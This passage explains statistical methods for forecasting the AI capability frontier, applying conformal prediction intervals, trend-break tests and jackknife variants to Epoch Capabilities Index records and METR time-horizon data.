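In the ECI example, the analyst keeps the slope of the six-record line but starts each forecast at the latest record. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.71, and 47 days of progress add 1.81 points, so the forecast for Claude Fable 5 is 163.52. The six calibration errors become −2.06, +1.16, +1.13, −1.00, +1.25 and +1.28, and they no longer trend upward. The interval is 163.52 ± 2.06, or 161.46 to 165.57, which contains the model's actual score of 162.48.

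If the records are independent noise around a line, this method gives wider intervals than necessary, because each error contains the noise in two records and so has a standard deviation √2 times as large. But coverage changes little. For example, suppose three successive errors are normally distributed and the larger of the first two is used as an upper limit for the third. The third error exceeds this limit 31.7% of the time, slightly less than the nominal 33.3%, because neighbouring errors are negatively correlated, which makes the last one slightly less likely to be the largest.

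Forecasting from a fixed line can greatly reduce coverage if the series is a random walk, while forecasting from the latest record mostly makes the intervals wider than necessary if it isn't. An analyst who can't tell which case applies has some reason to prefer the latest record. But record scores tend to be partly luck, so forecasts that start from the latest one will tend to be too high. Claude Fable 5 scored 1.04 points below its forecast.

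### Testing for a unit root

A series has a unit root when the effect of a shock never fades, as in a random walk. In an AR(1) series, this means φ = 1. The Dickey–Fuller test regresses the change in the error on the previous error. A coefficient near zero suggests a random walk, and one near −1 suggests independent noise.

The coefficient for the thirteen residuals is −0.97, which looks like independent noise. But its t-statistic is about −2.9, and the 5% critical value for a series this short is about −3.9, so the test doesn't reject a random walk. The threshold is stricter than in an ordinary regression, where −2.9 would be significant, because a random walk around a fitted line also tends to produce negative t-statistics.

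A random walk is hard to detect in a short series because the fitted line removes much of its wandering. With thirteen evenly spaced records, the residuals from a random walk have an average lag-1 autocorrelation of only around 0.3. The ECI residuals have an autocorrelation of 0.03, which is closer to the value for independent noise but only about one standard error from the value for a random walk. The thirteen records are therefore compatible both with an interval that keeps its nominal coverage and with one that misses 50% more often than it should.

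### Evidence for the 2024 acceleration

A break is a lasting change in the slope or level of a trend. The best-documented break in AI capability came in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* extended the ECI back to December 2021 and analysed 149 models up to December 2025, 17 of which set records.

Epoch AI compared one straight line with two connected lines. It tried 5,000 dates for the join and kept 8 April 2024, which gave the smallest squared errors. The slope rose from 8.3 points per year before that date to 15.5 after it.

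Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using AIC and BIC, scores that penalise each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. The second line reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. Epoch AI calculates from the BIC scores that the data favour the break by a factor of 5.7, which is moderate evidence. When it resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

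The 8 April date is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. The interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold.

These comparisons probably overstate the evidence for a break. AIC and BIC, as used here, treat the residuals as independent, but a random walk can easily look like two lines with different slopes. The redraws don't test for this because they come from the observed data, which already contain any bend. A better test would simulate many series with no break and count how often the method finds one.

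*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* ran such a simulation to test its own method, which reports an acceleration when the later slope is at least a set multiple of the earlier one. When the simulated data contained no acceleration, the method still reported one 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the series. When the simulated pace of progress doubled, it usually detected the change within two or three months. On the real data, the paper also found a break in April 2024, but the 1.95-fold speed-up was just under its twofold threshold, so the detector would not have reported an acceleration.

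METR's time horizons give a similar break date. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* repeatedly removed a random fifth of the records and refitted the break. The median date was April 2024, but the 5th percentile was the start of 2023. The two series are only partly independent evidence, because both depend heavily on coding and mathematics and cover many of the same AI models.

The cause of the break is also unclear. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, about five months after the estimated break. Several models without long reasoning steps also lie on the faster METR trend. Epoch AI notes that developers made several changes in the same few months, including heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Epoch AI also tested a fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives AI models five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks without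 outside tools. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Progress may have sped up mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check automatically.

### What a forecaster could have known

Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning records rises by about 6 points a year. Extended to 9 June 2026, it reaches 144, while Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. When it launched the index, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. The 18.5-point shortfall therefore corresponds to nearly four doublings.

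But no one could have made that exact forecast before the break. The line includes records up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and leaves out reasoning models that had already passed it. Only five records predate o1-mini, which came out on 12 September 2024. In the September 2026 table, a line through those five rises by 2.3 points a year and reaches 133 in June 2026, 29 points too low.

Other starting dates give a smaller miss. The Rosetta Stone paper used older models as well, and its extrapolation from September 2024 fell only slightly short over the following year.

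o1-mini, the first reasoning model, scored 7.4 points above the five-record line, while none of the five records was more than 1.5 points from it. An analyst could have seen the change of level on the day o1-mini was released, given what we know in hindsight about which models to group together.

The change of slope took longer to detect. In April 2025, after reasoning models had set four records, the 95% confidence interval for the slope of those records ran from about 3 to 28 points a year, which still included the old pace of 6. With o3-pro on 10 June 2025, nine months after o1-mini, the interval narrowed to about 8 to 21 and excluded the old pace for the first time. A forecaster could not have made this calculation then, because Epoch AI did not launch the index until later that year and the scores used here were refined with later benchmark results.

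Forecasters who used METR's data had the same trouble. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report mentioned that doubling times might have shortened to three to five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. An update confirmed the speed-up in January 2026. That month, Ajeya Cotra had to choose a doubling time to forecast the longest time horizon at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that the possible speed-up was a reason to raise the median to 24. The longest horizon was then about five hours. By April it was roughly 17, according to the website Globaia, so more than three quarters of the predicted doublings had happened in a third of the year.

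A second break may already be under way. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on its own version of the ECI had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI assistance with research probably explained much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. The data include unreleased models, so the public frontier could show the change later or not at all. Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as disclosed in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

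### Breaks in training compute

Training compute has a longer history, with larger breaks. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected estimates for 123 notable systems. Before about 2010, compute doubled roughly every 20 months, in line with the falling cost of computer chips. After deep learning took off, it doubled about every 6 months. Extending the older trend for five years would have predicted an eightfold increase, whereas the newer trend gives about a thousandfold increase.

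The paper also found a separate group of very large models, beginning in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems. Their compute then grew more slowly, doubling about every 10 months. This resembles the reasoning split in the ECI, since the level jumped when companies began building a new kind of system. A single trend fitted to both groups would not describe either one.

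The next break could be a slowdown. The Rosetta Stone paper gives slower growth in compute as one reason its capability forecast might be too high. Slower compute growth would be hard to confirm because few closed models have public compute estimates.

### Trend shapes that fit equally well

Several curves can pass all these checks and still give different forecasts. Moss's reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves of ability over time to METR's version 1.1 results: a straight line, a quadratic, a power law, and an S-curve that levels off. On the ability scale used, a straight line means exponential growth in time horizons.

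Moss compared the shapes by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their scores differed by about 6 points at most, too little to tell which was best. Fitting a fifth shape, which reaches infinity on a finite date, was even less informative because the estimated date hardly moved from Moss's starting assumption.

The three shapes that keep rising cross the same thresholds at quite different times. The table gives the mean dates when the 50% time horizon passes one month and 125 years, with 95% credible intervals (ranges that contain the date with 95% probability if the model is right).

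| Trend shape | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |

The S-curve almost never reaches either threshold. Moss also warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human completion times as known exactly.

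In the comments, a member of METR's staff objected that version 1.1 leaves out data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole history best. When Moss combined both versions, the scores moved even closer together, differing by at most about 3, but the longer series had a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well. Adding older data replaced uncertainty about the curve's shape with uncertainty about where to start it.

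The ECI has the same problem on a smaller scale. Adding a quadratic term to the line through the thirteen reasoning records reduces the residual standard deviation only from 1.16 to 1.15, and the extra coefficient is about one standard error from zero. Yet the forecast for 1 January 2027 is 172.2 from the curve and 170.0 from the line. A year later, the forecasts are 191 and 184. A conformal interval can't show which forecast is better, because its margin comes from past errors, which are almost the same size for the line and the curve.

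## Forecasting a date a year ahead instead of the next release

A planner may well need a forecast for a year or more ahead. A next-release interval doesn't apply to such a forecast, because the interval's margin comes from the errors of forecasts made only a few weeks or months ahead. An analyst who refits after every release forecasts only 53 days ahead on average.

Errors usually grow the further ahead we forecast. If the fitted slope is wrong by 1 point a year, the forecast is off by 0.15 points after 53 days and by 1 point after a year. Lasting shocks also add up. A year contains about seven reasoning records. If each brings an independent, normally distributed shock that persists, the standard deviation of the year-ahead error is √7, or 2.6, times that of the next-release error. An interval that contains 90% of next-release errors would then contain only 47% of year-ahead errors.

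If the records instead scatter independently around a line with a known slope, a forecast for next year is as accurate as one for next month. Thirteen records are too few to tell which case applies, so the analyst needs errors from forecasts made a year ahead.

The target also changes. The next release will probably be long past a year from now, so the natural target is the frontier on a chosen date. On an average day between September 2024 and June 2026, the standing record was 32 days old, and the trend rises about 1.3 points in 32 days. A line through the records therefore tends to overshoot the frontier on a given date.

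### Collecting errors at each horizon

The horizon h is the number of steps from the day of the forecast to the target. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, describe a procedure that calibrates each horizon on its own errors:

1. Pick a past date, fit the forecaster to what was known by then, and forecast every horizon of interest.
2. Move forward one step and repeat.
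3. Record the error of each forecast once its target date has passed.
4. For each horizon, sort only the errors made at that horizon and take the usual conformal rank. Call the result q(h).
5. Forecast from today and report the h-step forecast plus or minus q(h).

Longer horizons leave fewer past errors for calibration because the outcomes arrive later. An error from a forecast made at time j with horizon h is usable at time t only if j + h ≤ t (Wang and Girolimetto, 2026, *conformalForecast*). Over 24 months, monthly forecasts produce 24 one-month errors but 13 twelve-month errors.

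Pooling errors across horizons would give a larger sample, but the resulting margin would be too wide for short horizons and too narrow for long ones. For example, if independent normal shocks accumulate and the analyst computes one 90% margin from equal numbers of errors at horizons 1 to 12, that margin would contain nearly all one-step errors but only about 78% of twelve-step errors.

Separate calibration can work well in practice. Sabashvili (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting*, tested it on more than 3,000 monthly sales series with horizons up to 12 months. It met the 90% coverage target and had the best combined score for interval width and coverage. But that coverage is an average over all twelve horizons, so coverage at the longest could still fall short. Wang and Hyndman do not prove a coverage guarantee for this plain version of the method.

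On the ECI, an analyst can start once three reasoning records exist and make a new forecast at each record. Four year-ahead forecasts had reached their target dates by 1 September 2026:

| Forecast made | Records used | Target date | Forecast | Frontier | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Mar 2025 | 3 | 31 Mar 2026 | 159.81 | 158.55 | −1.26 |
| 16 Apr 2025 | 4 | 16 Apr 2026 | 162.15 | 158.55 | −3.60 |
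| 10 Jun 2025 | 5 | 10 Jun 2026 | 162.63 | 162.48 | −0.15 |
| 7 Aug 2025 | 6 | 7 Aug 2026 | 164.32 | 162.48 | −1.84 |

All four errors are negative, as the flat stretches between records would suggest. The largest would have shrunk from 3.60 to 0.74 if the target date had been one week later, because GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April 2026.

Four errors are enough for a finite 80% interval. For 1 September 2027, the line through all thirteen records gives 179.4, so the interval would run from 175.8 to 183.0. But all four forecast periods include the same 236 days, from 7 August 2025 to 31 March 2026, which make up nearly two thirds of each period. The reasoning frontier up to June 2026 spans 635 days, which is long enough for only one year-long forecast period without overlap. A finite split conformal interval based on one error can guarantee at most 50% coverage.

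### Overlapping errors with independent shocks

Overlap creates dependence even if the underlying shocks have none. Take eight independent monthly shocks:

+1, +2, −1, 0, +3, −2, +1, −1.

If shocks persist and the forecaster knows the trend, each three-month error is the sum of three successive monthly shocks. The six errors are 2, 1, 2, 1, 2 and −2. The +3 shock is part of the third, fourth and fifth errors, so one surprising month affects half the calibration set. At most two of the six errors can come from periods that don't overlap.

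The errors of two h-step forecasts made j steps apart share h − j shocks. If the shocks have equal variance, the errors' correlation is (h − j)/h, which reaches zero when j = h, so the dependence lasts h − 1 steps. Wang and Hyndman show that the best possible forecasts of a linear autoregressive series have errors with this moving-average structure, though the shocks are weighted unequally. If the weights are equal, the errors of year-ahead forecasts made one month apart have a correlation of 11/12, or about 0.92.

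The new error shares no shocks with the calibration errors, because its year starts after theirs have ended. Coverage still suffers, because the calibration errors come from overlapping years and so resemble one another. Suppose the analyst has three year-ahead errors from consecutive months and uses the largest as an upper limit. If the three were independent, the new error would exceed the limit 25% of the time. With overlapping years and normally distributed shocks, it does so 42% of the time. With a single calibration error the rate would be 50%, so the two extra forecasts reduce it by only 8 percentage points.

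More data doesn't help much if the horizon is a large share of the series. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (Chudý, Karmakar and Wu, 2019) tested a related method that forecasts the average of the next m values from the quantiles of past overlapping m-value averages. They simulated series of 260 observations with short-lived dependence. The nominal 90% intervals had 85% coverage at m = 20 but only 48% at m = 130, half the length of the series. At that horizon, the typical interval was less than half as wide as it should have been. With long-memory data, coverage was 37%.

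Resampling blocks of the series and smoothing the quantiles raised coverage from 48% to 78%, still well short of the target. The ECI case is harder in one respect, because a year is 57% of the 635 days.

### Covering a whole path

When a forecast gives a 90% interval for each of the next twelve months, the 90% is marginal coverage, meaning that each interval on its own contains its outcome 90% of the time. Joint coverage, the probability that all twelve intervals contain their outcomes, would be 0.9¹², or about 28%, if misses in different months were independent. Misses usually occur together, which raises joint coverage, but never above 90%.

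The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed error rate α equally among the H horizons, so each interval has an error rate of α/H. The chance of at least one miss can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so joint coverage is at least 1 − α if each interval achieves its own level. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) notes that this requires no assumption about dependence between horizons. But the correction doesn't make the individual intervals valid. The standard proof treats many separate time series as exchangeable, while the ECI is a single series.

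The correction also needs far more calibration data. *EMForecaster* (2025), which forecasts electromagnetic exposure in wireless networks, gives the rank at each horizon as ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/H)⌉, where n is the number of errors at that horizon. The interval is finite only if n ≥ H/α − 1. For 90% joint coverage, this requires at least 9 errors for one horizon, 39 at each of four quarterly horizons, and 119 at each of twelve monthly ones. Collecting 119 twelve-month errors from monthly forecasts takes nearly eleven years, and most of the errors overlap.

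A method that needs fewer past paths gives each path a single conformity score, the largest error along it. Because errors grow with the horizon, the analyst first divides each by a typical size for its horizon, such as √h if shocks accumulate. With that scaling, the band at horizon h is the forecast plus or minus q√h, where q is the conformal quantile of the scores. A finite 90% band needs only nine paths, however many horizons each path has. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) chooses the weights for scaling the errors by optimisation. It uses one calibration set for the weights and a second for q, since reusing paths would break exchangeability.

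*Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) develops a joint method for a single stationary series. The method estimates each horizon's typical error from the M most recent past errors, and the forecaster uses the last L observations. Part of the bound on the coverage error grows like √((M + L + 2H)/n), where H is the path length, so longer paths need more data. With a twelve-month path, even the smallest settings (M = 1 and L = 0) need 24 months of data to produce the first calibration score, and the reasoning frontier had 21 months by June 2026.

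### Turning score intervals into date intervals

Many forecasting questions name a score and ask for a date. The answer comes from reading a band sideways. Draw a horizontal line at the threshold. The upper edge of the band meets it first, which gives the earliest plausible date, and the lower edge meets it last, which gives the latest. These rows from Epoch AI's 90% band for the next reasoning record show how it works:

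| Release date | Lower edge | Trend | Upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Apr 2026 | 157.46 | 160.40 | 165.09 |
| 20 Aug 2026 | 161.49 | 164.75 | 170.19 |
| 27 Aug 2026 | 161.74 | 165.02 | 170.51 |
| 3 Dec 2026 | 165.21 | 168.83 | 175.03 |
| 1 Jan 2027 | 166.23 | 169.95 | 176.37 |

The upper edge of the interval crosses 165 in the week ending 30 April 2026, the trend crosses it in late August, and the lower edge crosses it in the week ending 3 December, so the date range is about seven months. An analyst who knew that the frontier was still at 162.48 on 1 September could narrow the range to its last three months.

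For a threshold of 170, the table gives an earliest crossing date of August 2026, when the upper edge of the band reaches 170. It gives no latest date because the lower edge is still at 166.23 when the published band ends. If the lower edge kept rising at its late-2026 pace of 13 points a year, it would reach 170 in April 2027.

Some bands never give a latest date for reaching the threshold, however far they extend, so the date range has to stay open at the late end. If the margin grows by 15 points a year while the trend rises by 14, the lower edge falls and never reaches the threshold. The same happens when there are too few calibration errors, because the margin is then infinite and the lower edge is at minus infinity. Replacing that lower edge with the standing record doesn't help, since the record is below the threshold.

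Date ranges need joint coverage because the analyst scans the whole band for crossings, and a miss at any date can make the range wrong. Suppose a noisy series has a 5% chance of exceeding the band's upper edge on each of twelve dates. If those events were independent, the series would have a 46% chance of exceeding the edge at least once, and could cross the threshold before the range begins. Epoch AI's band has a nominal 90% level at each release date separately, and only for a new record, so the date ranges read from it are not 90% intervals.

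*Conformal Prediction Regions for Continuous-Time Trajectories under Random Sampling* (2026) extends a prediction band from sampled times to the times between them, using a known limit on how fast the series can change. The AI frontier has no such limit, since one release can raise it by several points in a day. But the frontier never falls unless a refit lowers it, so without a refit, its values at two dates bound all its values between them.

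That property also allows a date forecast that needs fewer calibration errors, 19 per horizon instead of 119 with a 5% error rate for each limit. The analyst fixes an early and a late date in advance, then checks whether an upper limit at the first is below the threshold and a lower limit at the second is above it. If so, and both limits hold, the crossing comes between the two dates. The disadvantage is that the dates may be poorly chosen, in which case the limits give no closed range.

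### Calibrating along the axis of extrapolation

Scaling-law research has a similar extrapolation problem. A scaling law predicts an AI model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from its size and training. Researchers fit the law to small, cheap training runs and extrapolate to expensive ones. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposes a formula that also covers repeated training on the same data, and an appendix puts conformal bands around the formula's forecasts.

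They calibrate on errors from extrapolation, not from randomly held-out runs. For a forecast at higher compute, they sort the training runs by compute, fit the law to the lowest 40% and predict all the runs above that cut. They record the difference between the logarithms of predicted and actual loss. They then move the cut up in steps of 5 percentage points, refitting each time, until it passes 85%. They use the pooled errors to set separate upper and lower margins for a 90% band, leaving 5% outside on each side. The same method works when the runs are sorted by unique training data instead of compute.

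Bryant and Liu show the bands for held-out runs at the top of two grids, roughly the largest tenth by compute or the group with the most unique data. On runs from the Chinchilla study of language models, their formula's typical error at high compute was about 0.8%. On small models trained on a collection of simple stories, it was 0.183 in log loss, or roughly 20%. All four formulas they compared had wider bands on the small models, so the bands did widen when extrapolation was harder.

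A third test used Farseer, another set of language-model runs. The seven test runs had 1.7 to 5.4 times the compute of any run in Farseer's 400-point grid. Bryant and Liu's formula and Farseer's own both predicted the observed losses closely, with narrow bands. The older Chinchilla formula overestimated the losses and had a wider band. The appendix plots these bands but reports no coverage rate, so it doesn't establish that they contain 90% of outcomes.

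The construction does not guarantee it either. On a 400-point grid, the ten cuts produce about 1,500 errors from only 240 different runs, and each of the largest runs appears ten times. The pool also mixes short extrapolations with long ones, as in the pooled-horizons example.

Forecasts for a calendar date can be calibrated the same way, on past forecasts that extrapolated as far as the new one does, but less data is available. Moving the cut from the fifth to the eleventh of the thirteen reasoning records gives 35 errors. That is more than the 19 needed for a finite 90% band with separate margins, but the 35 errors involve only eight outcomes. Only one error spans about a year, the 364 days from o3-pro to Claude Fable 5. It is 0.11 points in size, far too small to be a believable margin for a year-ahead forecast.

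The runs in a training grid also share conditions that vary in historical data. Bryant and Liu stress that each fit applies only to one family of architectures, one data distribution and one training recipe. Between 2024 and 2026, AI developers changed all three, and the switch to reasoning models changed the trend. Researchers with too few calibration runs can also train more models. Bryant and Liu's four sets of experiments took about 206 GPU-hours in total, whereas getting another independent year-ahead error for the ECI takes another year.

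## Getting more out of a short series

An analyst who can't wait for more records can try to use the existing ones more fully. The even split used six records to fit the line and six to calibrate the interval, which is too few for 90% coverage. Two methods use every record for both purposes. A third method, pooling, uses calibration errors from other benchmarks.

### Trying out candidate values

Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2018), in *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning*, build a prediction interval by trying possible future values one at a time. For the next record, the steps are:

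1. Pick a candidate value and add it to the data as if it were real.
2. Fit the forecaster to all the points, candidate included, and compute every residual.
3. Shift the residuals around a cycle, so that each takes a turn in last place.
4. Count the shifts, including the original order, that put a residual at least as large as the candidate's in last place, ignoring signs. The p-value is this count divided by the number of shifts.
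5. Keep the candidate if its p-value is greater than α. The prediction interval consists of all the values kept.

Suppose the candidate for 9 June 2026 is 166. The line through the twelve earlier records predicts 161.78, but refitting it with the candidate included raises the prediction to 162.82. The candidate's residual is therefore 3.18, and the next largest is GPT-5 Pro's, at 2.49. Only the original order has a residual as large as 3.18 in last place, so the p-value is 1/13, or 0.077, and 166 falls outside a 90% interval. Claude Fable 5's actual score of 162.48 has a p-value of 8/13.

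Repeating this for every candidate gives a 90% interval from 158.56 to 164.95 and an 80% interval from 159.33 to 164.15. For a straight line, the endpoints can be found with simple algebra. With a more complicated forecaster, the analyst tries a grid of candidate values and may have to refit the forecaster for each one.

With thirteen points, all p-values are multiples of 1/13. A 90% interval excludes a candidate only if its residual is the largest of the thirteen, which would give coverage of 12/13, or 92%, if all the ranks were equally likely. A 95% interval excludes only candidates with p-values of 0.05 or less, but the smallest possible p-value is 1/13, or about 0.077, so the interval is infinite.

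### Why the shifts work

The method has exact coverage if the data have the same joint distribution after every shift. The score of an arrangement is the size of its last residual, and the cutoff is the ⌈(1 − α)n⌉-th smallest score among all n shifts, so at most a share α of the shifts score above it. Shifting an already shifted series produces the same n arrangements, so the cutoff doesn't depend on which one the analyst observed. The interval misses only when the observed arrangement scores above the cutoff, which happens with probability at most α if all n arrangements are equally likely.

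This condition is weaker than exchangeability. For example, thirteen coin tosses, each scored 0 or 1, could be arranged in a circle, with each value in the series being the sum of a toss and the next one. Shifting these values around the circle doesn't change their joint distribution, but shuffling them does, because it can put a 2 next to a 0, which is impossible in the original order because neighbouring values share a toss.

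The ECI records don't meet even this weaker condition. Each observation is a date and a score, and the dates only increase, so the candidate is always at the far end of the line, where a point has more influence on the fit. The candidate pulls the line 25% of the way towards itself, compared with an average of 15% for the thirteen points. If the records scatter independently around a straight trend, this makes the candidate's residual a little smaller than most of the others, and the interval probably misses slightly less often than one time in thirteen.

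Random-walk errors have the opposite effect. In a long series, they give the last residual from a fitted line twice the average variance, so it is the largest more often than the method assumes. The 90% interval is finite, but it is no more robust to random-walk errors than the split interval.

### Blocks of three records

Shifting by one record at a time is natural when the forecast covers only the next record. With an ordinary line, this amounts to ranking the thirteen residuals. Longer blocks are useful when the score depends on several neighbouring errors, as in a joint forecast of the next three records. The analyst can then shift in steps of three to keep the blocks intact.

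Grouping the points into blocks of three greatly reduces the number of comparisons. Thirteen points don't divide evenly into threes, so suppose the analyst drops o1-mini and keeps twelve, including the candidate. The four resulting blocks allow four shifts, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/4 and the highest coverage with a finite interval is 75%. If the target is still a single record, the method compares the candidate's residual only with those of o3, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.3 Codex, which come last in the other three blocks.

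A finite 90% interval needs ten blocks, or thirty points, more than twice as many as the ECI frontier has.

Overlapping blocks restore the finer p-values. For a forecast of the next three records, the twelve existing records and three candidates give fifteen overlapping windows of three, so the smallest p-value is 1/15 and a 90% region is possible. But the finer p-values come from reusing the same errors. Each residual now appears in three windows, and two of the windows join the newest errors to the oldest.

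### Approximate coverage with dependent errors

For ordinary time series, Chernozhukov and colleagues prove approximate coverage under two conditions. First, the errors must be stationary and lose their dependence quickly enough (they use strong mixing, a weaker condition than β-mixing) that the distribution of the shifted scores approximates the error distribution. Second, the fitted residuals must be close to the true errors, which requires a forecaster that approaches the true trend as data accumulate. Split conformal doesn't need the second condition, since a bad forecaster only widens its interval.

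Their bound on the coverage error is

6δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 2D(δ₂ + 2√δ₂) + γ₁ + γ₂.

δ₁ is the gap between the distribution of the shifted scores and the true one, δ₂ is the typical difference between fitted and true scores, D is the highest value of the score's probability density, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the chances that these limits fail. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, D is about 0.8. Even if δ₂ were 0.01 and δ₁, γ₁ and γ₂ were zero, the bound would allow a coverage error of 38 percentage points. With thirteen records, the level of the line alone is uncertain by about 0.28 standard deviations, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

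The method did much better than this in simulation. Chernozhukov and colleagues generated series of 100 and 200 observations with AR(1) errors and 100 explanatory variables, only five of which mattered. Over 2,000 runs, coverage stayed very close to 90% across a wide range of autocorrelation and fell short only when the autocorrelation was very high. The intervals began to shrink above an autocorrelation of about 0.6, although the error variance was held constant. A highly autocorrelated series varies less within one sample than over the long run, so the sample understates the errors. The simulation also had no trend to extrapolate, because the explanatory variables came from the same distribution every time.

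### The jackknife and the missing future

The jackknife is an older method that uses every observation both to fit the forecaster and to measure its error. The analyst leaves out one observation, fits the forecaster to the rest and records its error on the one left out. After repeating this for every observation, the analyst fits the forecaster to all the data and uses a high quantile of the recorded errors as the margin.

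With exchangeable data, this works well if the forecaster is stable, meaning that leaving out one observation hardly changes its predictions. In a time series, it can fail because the forecaster is fitted to data from just after the observation it is predicting. Jiang and colleagues call this a "two-sided" problem, whereas a real forecast is "one-sided" because it uses only earlier data.

Their main simulation shows how much this can matter. It uses a series of 200 values, each a list of numbers, so that the simulation can vary the list's length, or dimension. Each value is the sum of the current and previous random shocks, and the task is to predict the next value from the current one. The forecaster finds the two past values most similar to the current one and averages the values that followed them.

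In high dimensions, the values most similar to a middle value are its neighbours, because each shares a shock with it. The values that followed these neighbours lie on either side of the target, and each contains one of the target's two shocks, so the error has a variance of 1 per dimension. For the real forecast, the later neighbour doesn't exist yet, so the forecaster uses an unrelated value in its place, and the variance rises to 2. The jackknife margin is therefore too small by a factor of about √2. Nearly all errors in high dimensions have about the same length, so a margin this small misses most of the time.

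The jackknife had reasonable coverage in this simulation when the dimension was small, but it can also fail on one-dimensional series. In another of their simulations, the series moves through epochs of random length, 20 steps on average, and the outcome depends on the length of the current epoch. The forecaster estimates this length by counting the observations in the epoch. The count is nearly complete for a point in the middle of the series, but too low for the newest point because its epoch is still going on. The jackknife's coverage fell far below 90% for most of the forecasters they tried.

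An AI forecaster has a similar problem with anything that becomes clear only in hindsight, such as the separate trend for reasoning models.

### Leaving out a window

Jiang and colleagues fix the jackknife by also leaving out the observations that come just after the one being predicted. Their leave-a-window-out method has three steps:

1. Choose a window length τ.
2. For each observation k, fit the forecaster to everything except k and the next τ observations, and record the error at k.
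3. Fit the forecaster to all n observations. The interval is its forecast plus or minus the recorded error at rank ⌈(1 − α)n⌉.

Setting τ = 0 gives the ordinary jackknife. The simulation with 200 observations used τ = 5, and coverage was close to 90%, about the same as with split conformal. The prediction regions were smaller because the forecaster could use all the data. The pattern was similar in hourly road traffic and ten-minute solar power data. On these two datasets, the ordinary jackknife did worst on the solar data with a nearest-neighbour forecaster, and leaving out a window brought coverage back close to the target.

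The table applies both methods to the twelve reasoning records before Claude Fable 5, with a straight line and τ = 2.

| Record left out | Jackknife error | Error with the next two records also left out |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | −1.24 | −0.40 |
| o1 | +2.08 | +2.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.52 | −0.32 |
| o3 | +1.56 | +1.55 |
| o3-pro | −0.32 | −0.55 |
| GPT-5 | −0.03 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5 Pro | −2.29 | −2.46 |
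| Gemini 3 Pro | −1.04 | −1.22 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | +0.23 | +0.16 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | −0.96 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | +0.56 | +1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | +2.33 | +2.33 |

For 90% coverage, the interval uses the error of rank ⌈0.9 × 12⌉ = 11, the second-largest. The jackknife interval is 161.78 ± 2.29, or 159.49 to 164.08. Leaving out the window widens it slightly, to between 159.32 and 164.25. Both intervals contain 162.48, and both are about as wide as the even split's interval, whose theoretical coverage was only 86%.

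### What the guarantee requires

The theory places the series on a circle, but the first and last values of the coin series used earlier share no toss. Thirteen of its values use fourteen tosses. Joining those tosses in a circle adds a fourteenth value, which uses the last toss and the first. The first thirteen values of this circular series have the same distribution as the original. Jiang and colleagues call this a cyclic embedding. A stationary series whose dependence ends after τ steps has a cyclic embedding with τ extra values.

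On the circle, every point has the same relation to the gap after it, so the errors at all the points have the same distribution. The forecaster must also be stable. With probability at least 1 − ν, leaving out a randomly placed block of τ + 1 observations must change the error at the new point by no more than t. If the analyst widens the interval by t on each side, coverage is then at least

1 − α − 2√ν − (τ + 1)/n.

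In the ECI example, leaving out up to three neighbouring records changes the June 2026 forecast by at most 1.1 points. If we treat this as a fixed limit, t is 1.1 and ν is 0. The guaranteed coverage is then 90% − 3/12, or 65%, for a wider interval of 161.78 ± 3.57. Even this guarantee assumes that the series has a cyclic embedding, which a series with an upward trend lacks. The result could apply to the errors around a known trend, but here the analyst has to estimate the trend from the same twelve records.

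The bound is also loose for longer series. With 200 observations, a two-nearest-neighbour forecaster and τ = 5, ν is 2 × 6/200 = 0.06 and the guaranteed coverage is only 38%, although the measured coverage was close to 90%. For series that mix but have no exact embedding, one version of the theorem allows a coverage loss of 5√(ν + (2τ + 2)/n + 2β(τ)). With τ = 5, limiting that loss to 10 percentage points would take 30,000 observations, even if ν and β(τ) were zero.

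Jiang and colleagues give no rule for choosing τ from the data while keeping the guarantee. They suggest making τ at least as long as the dependence lasts, judged from autocorrelations or knowledge of the subject. Twelve records are too few to estimate the autocorrelations reliably, and the choice of two records above is a guess.

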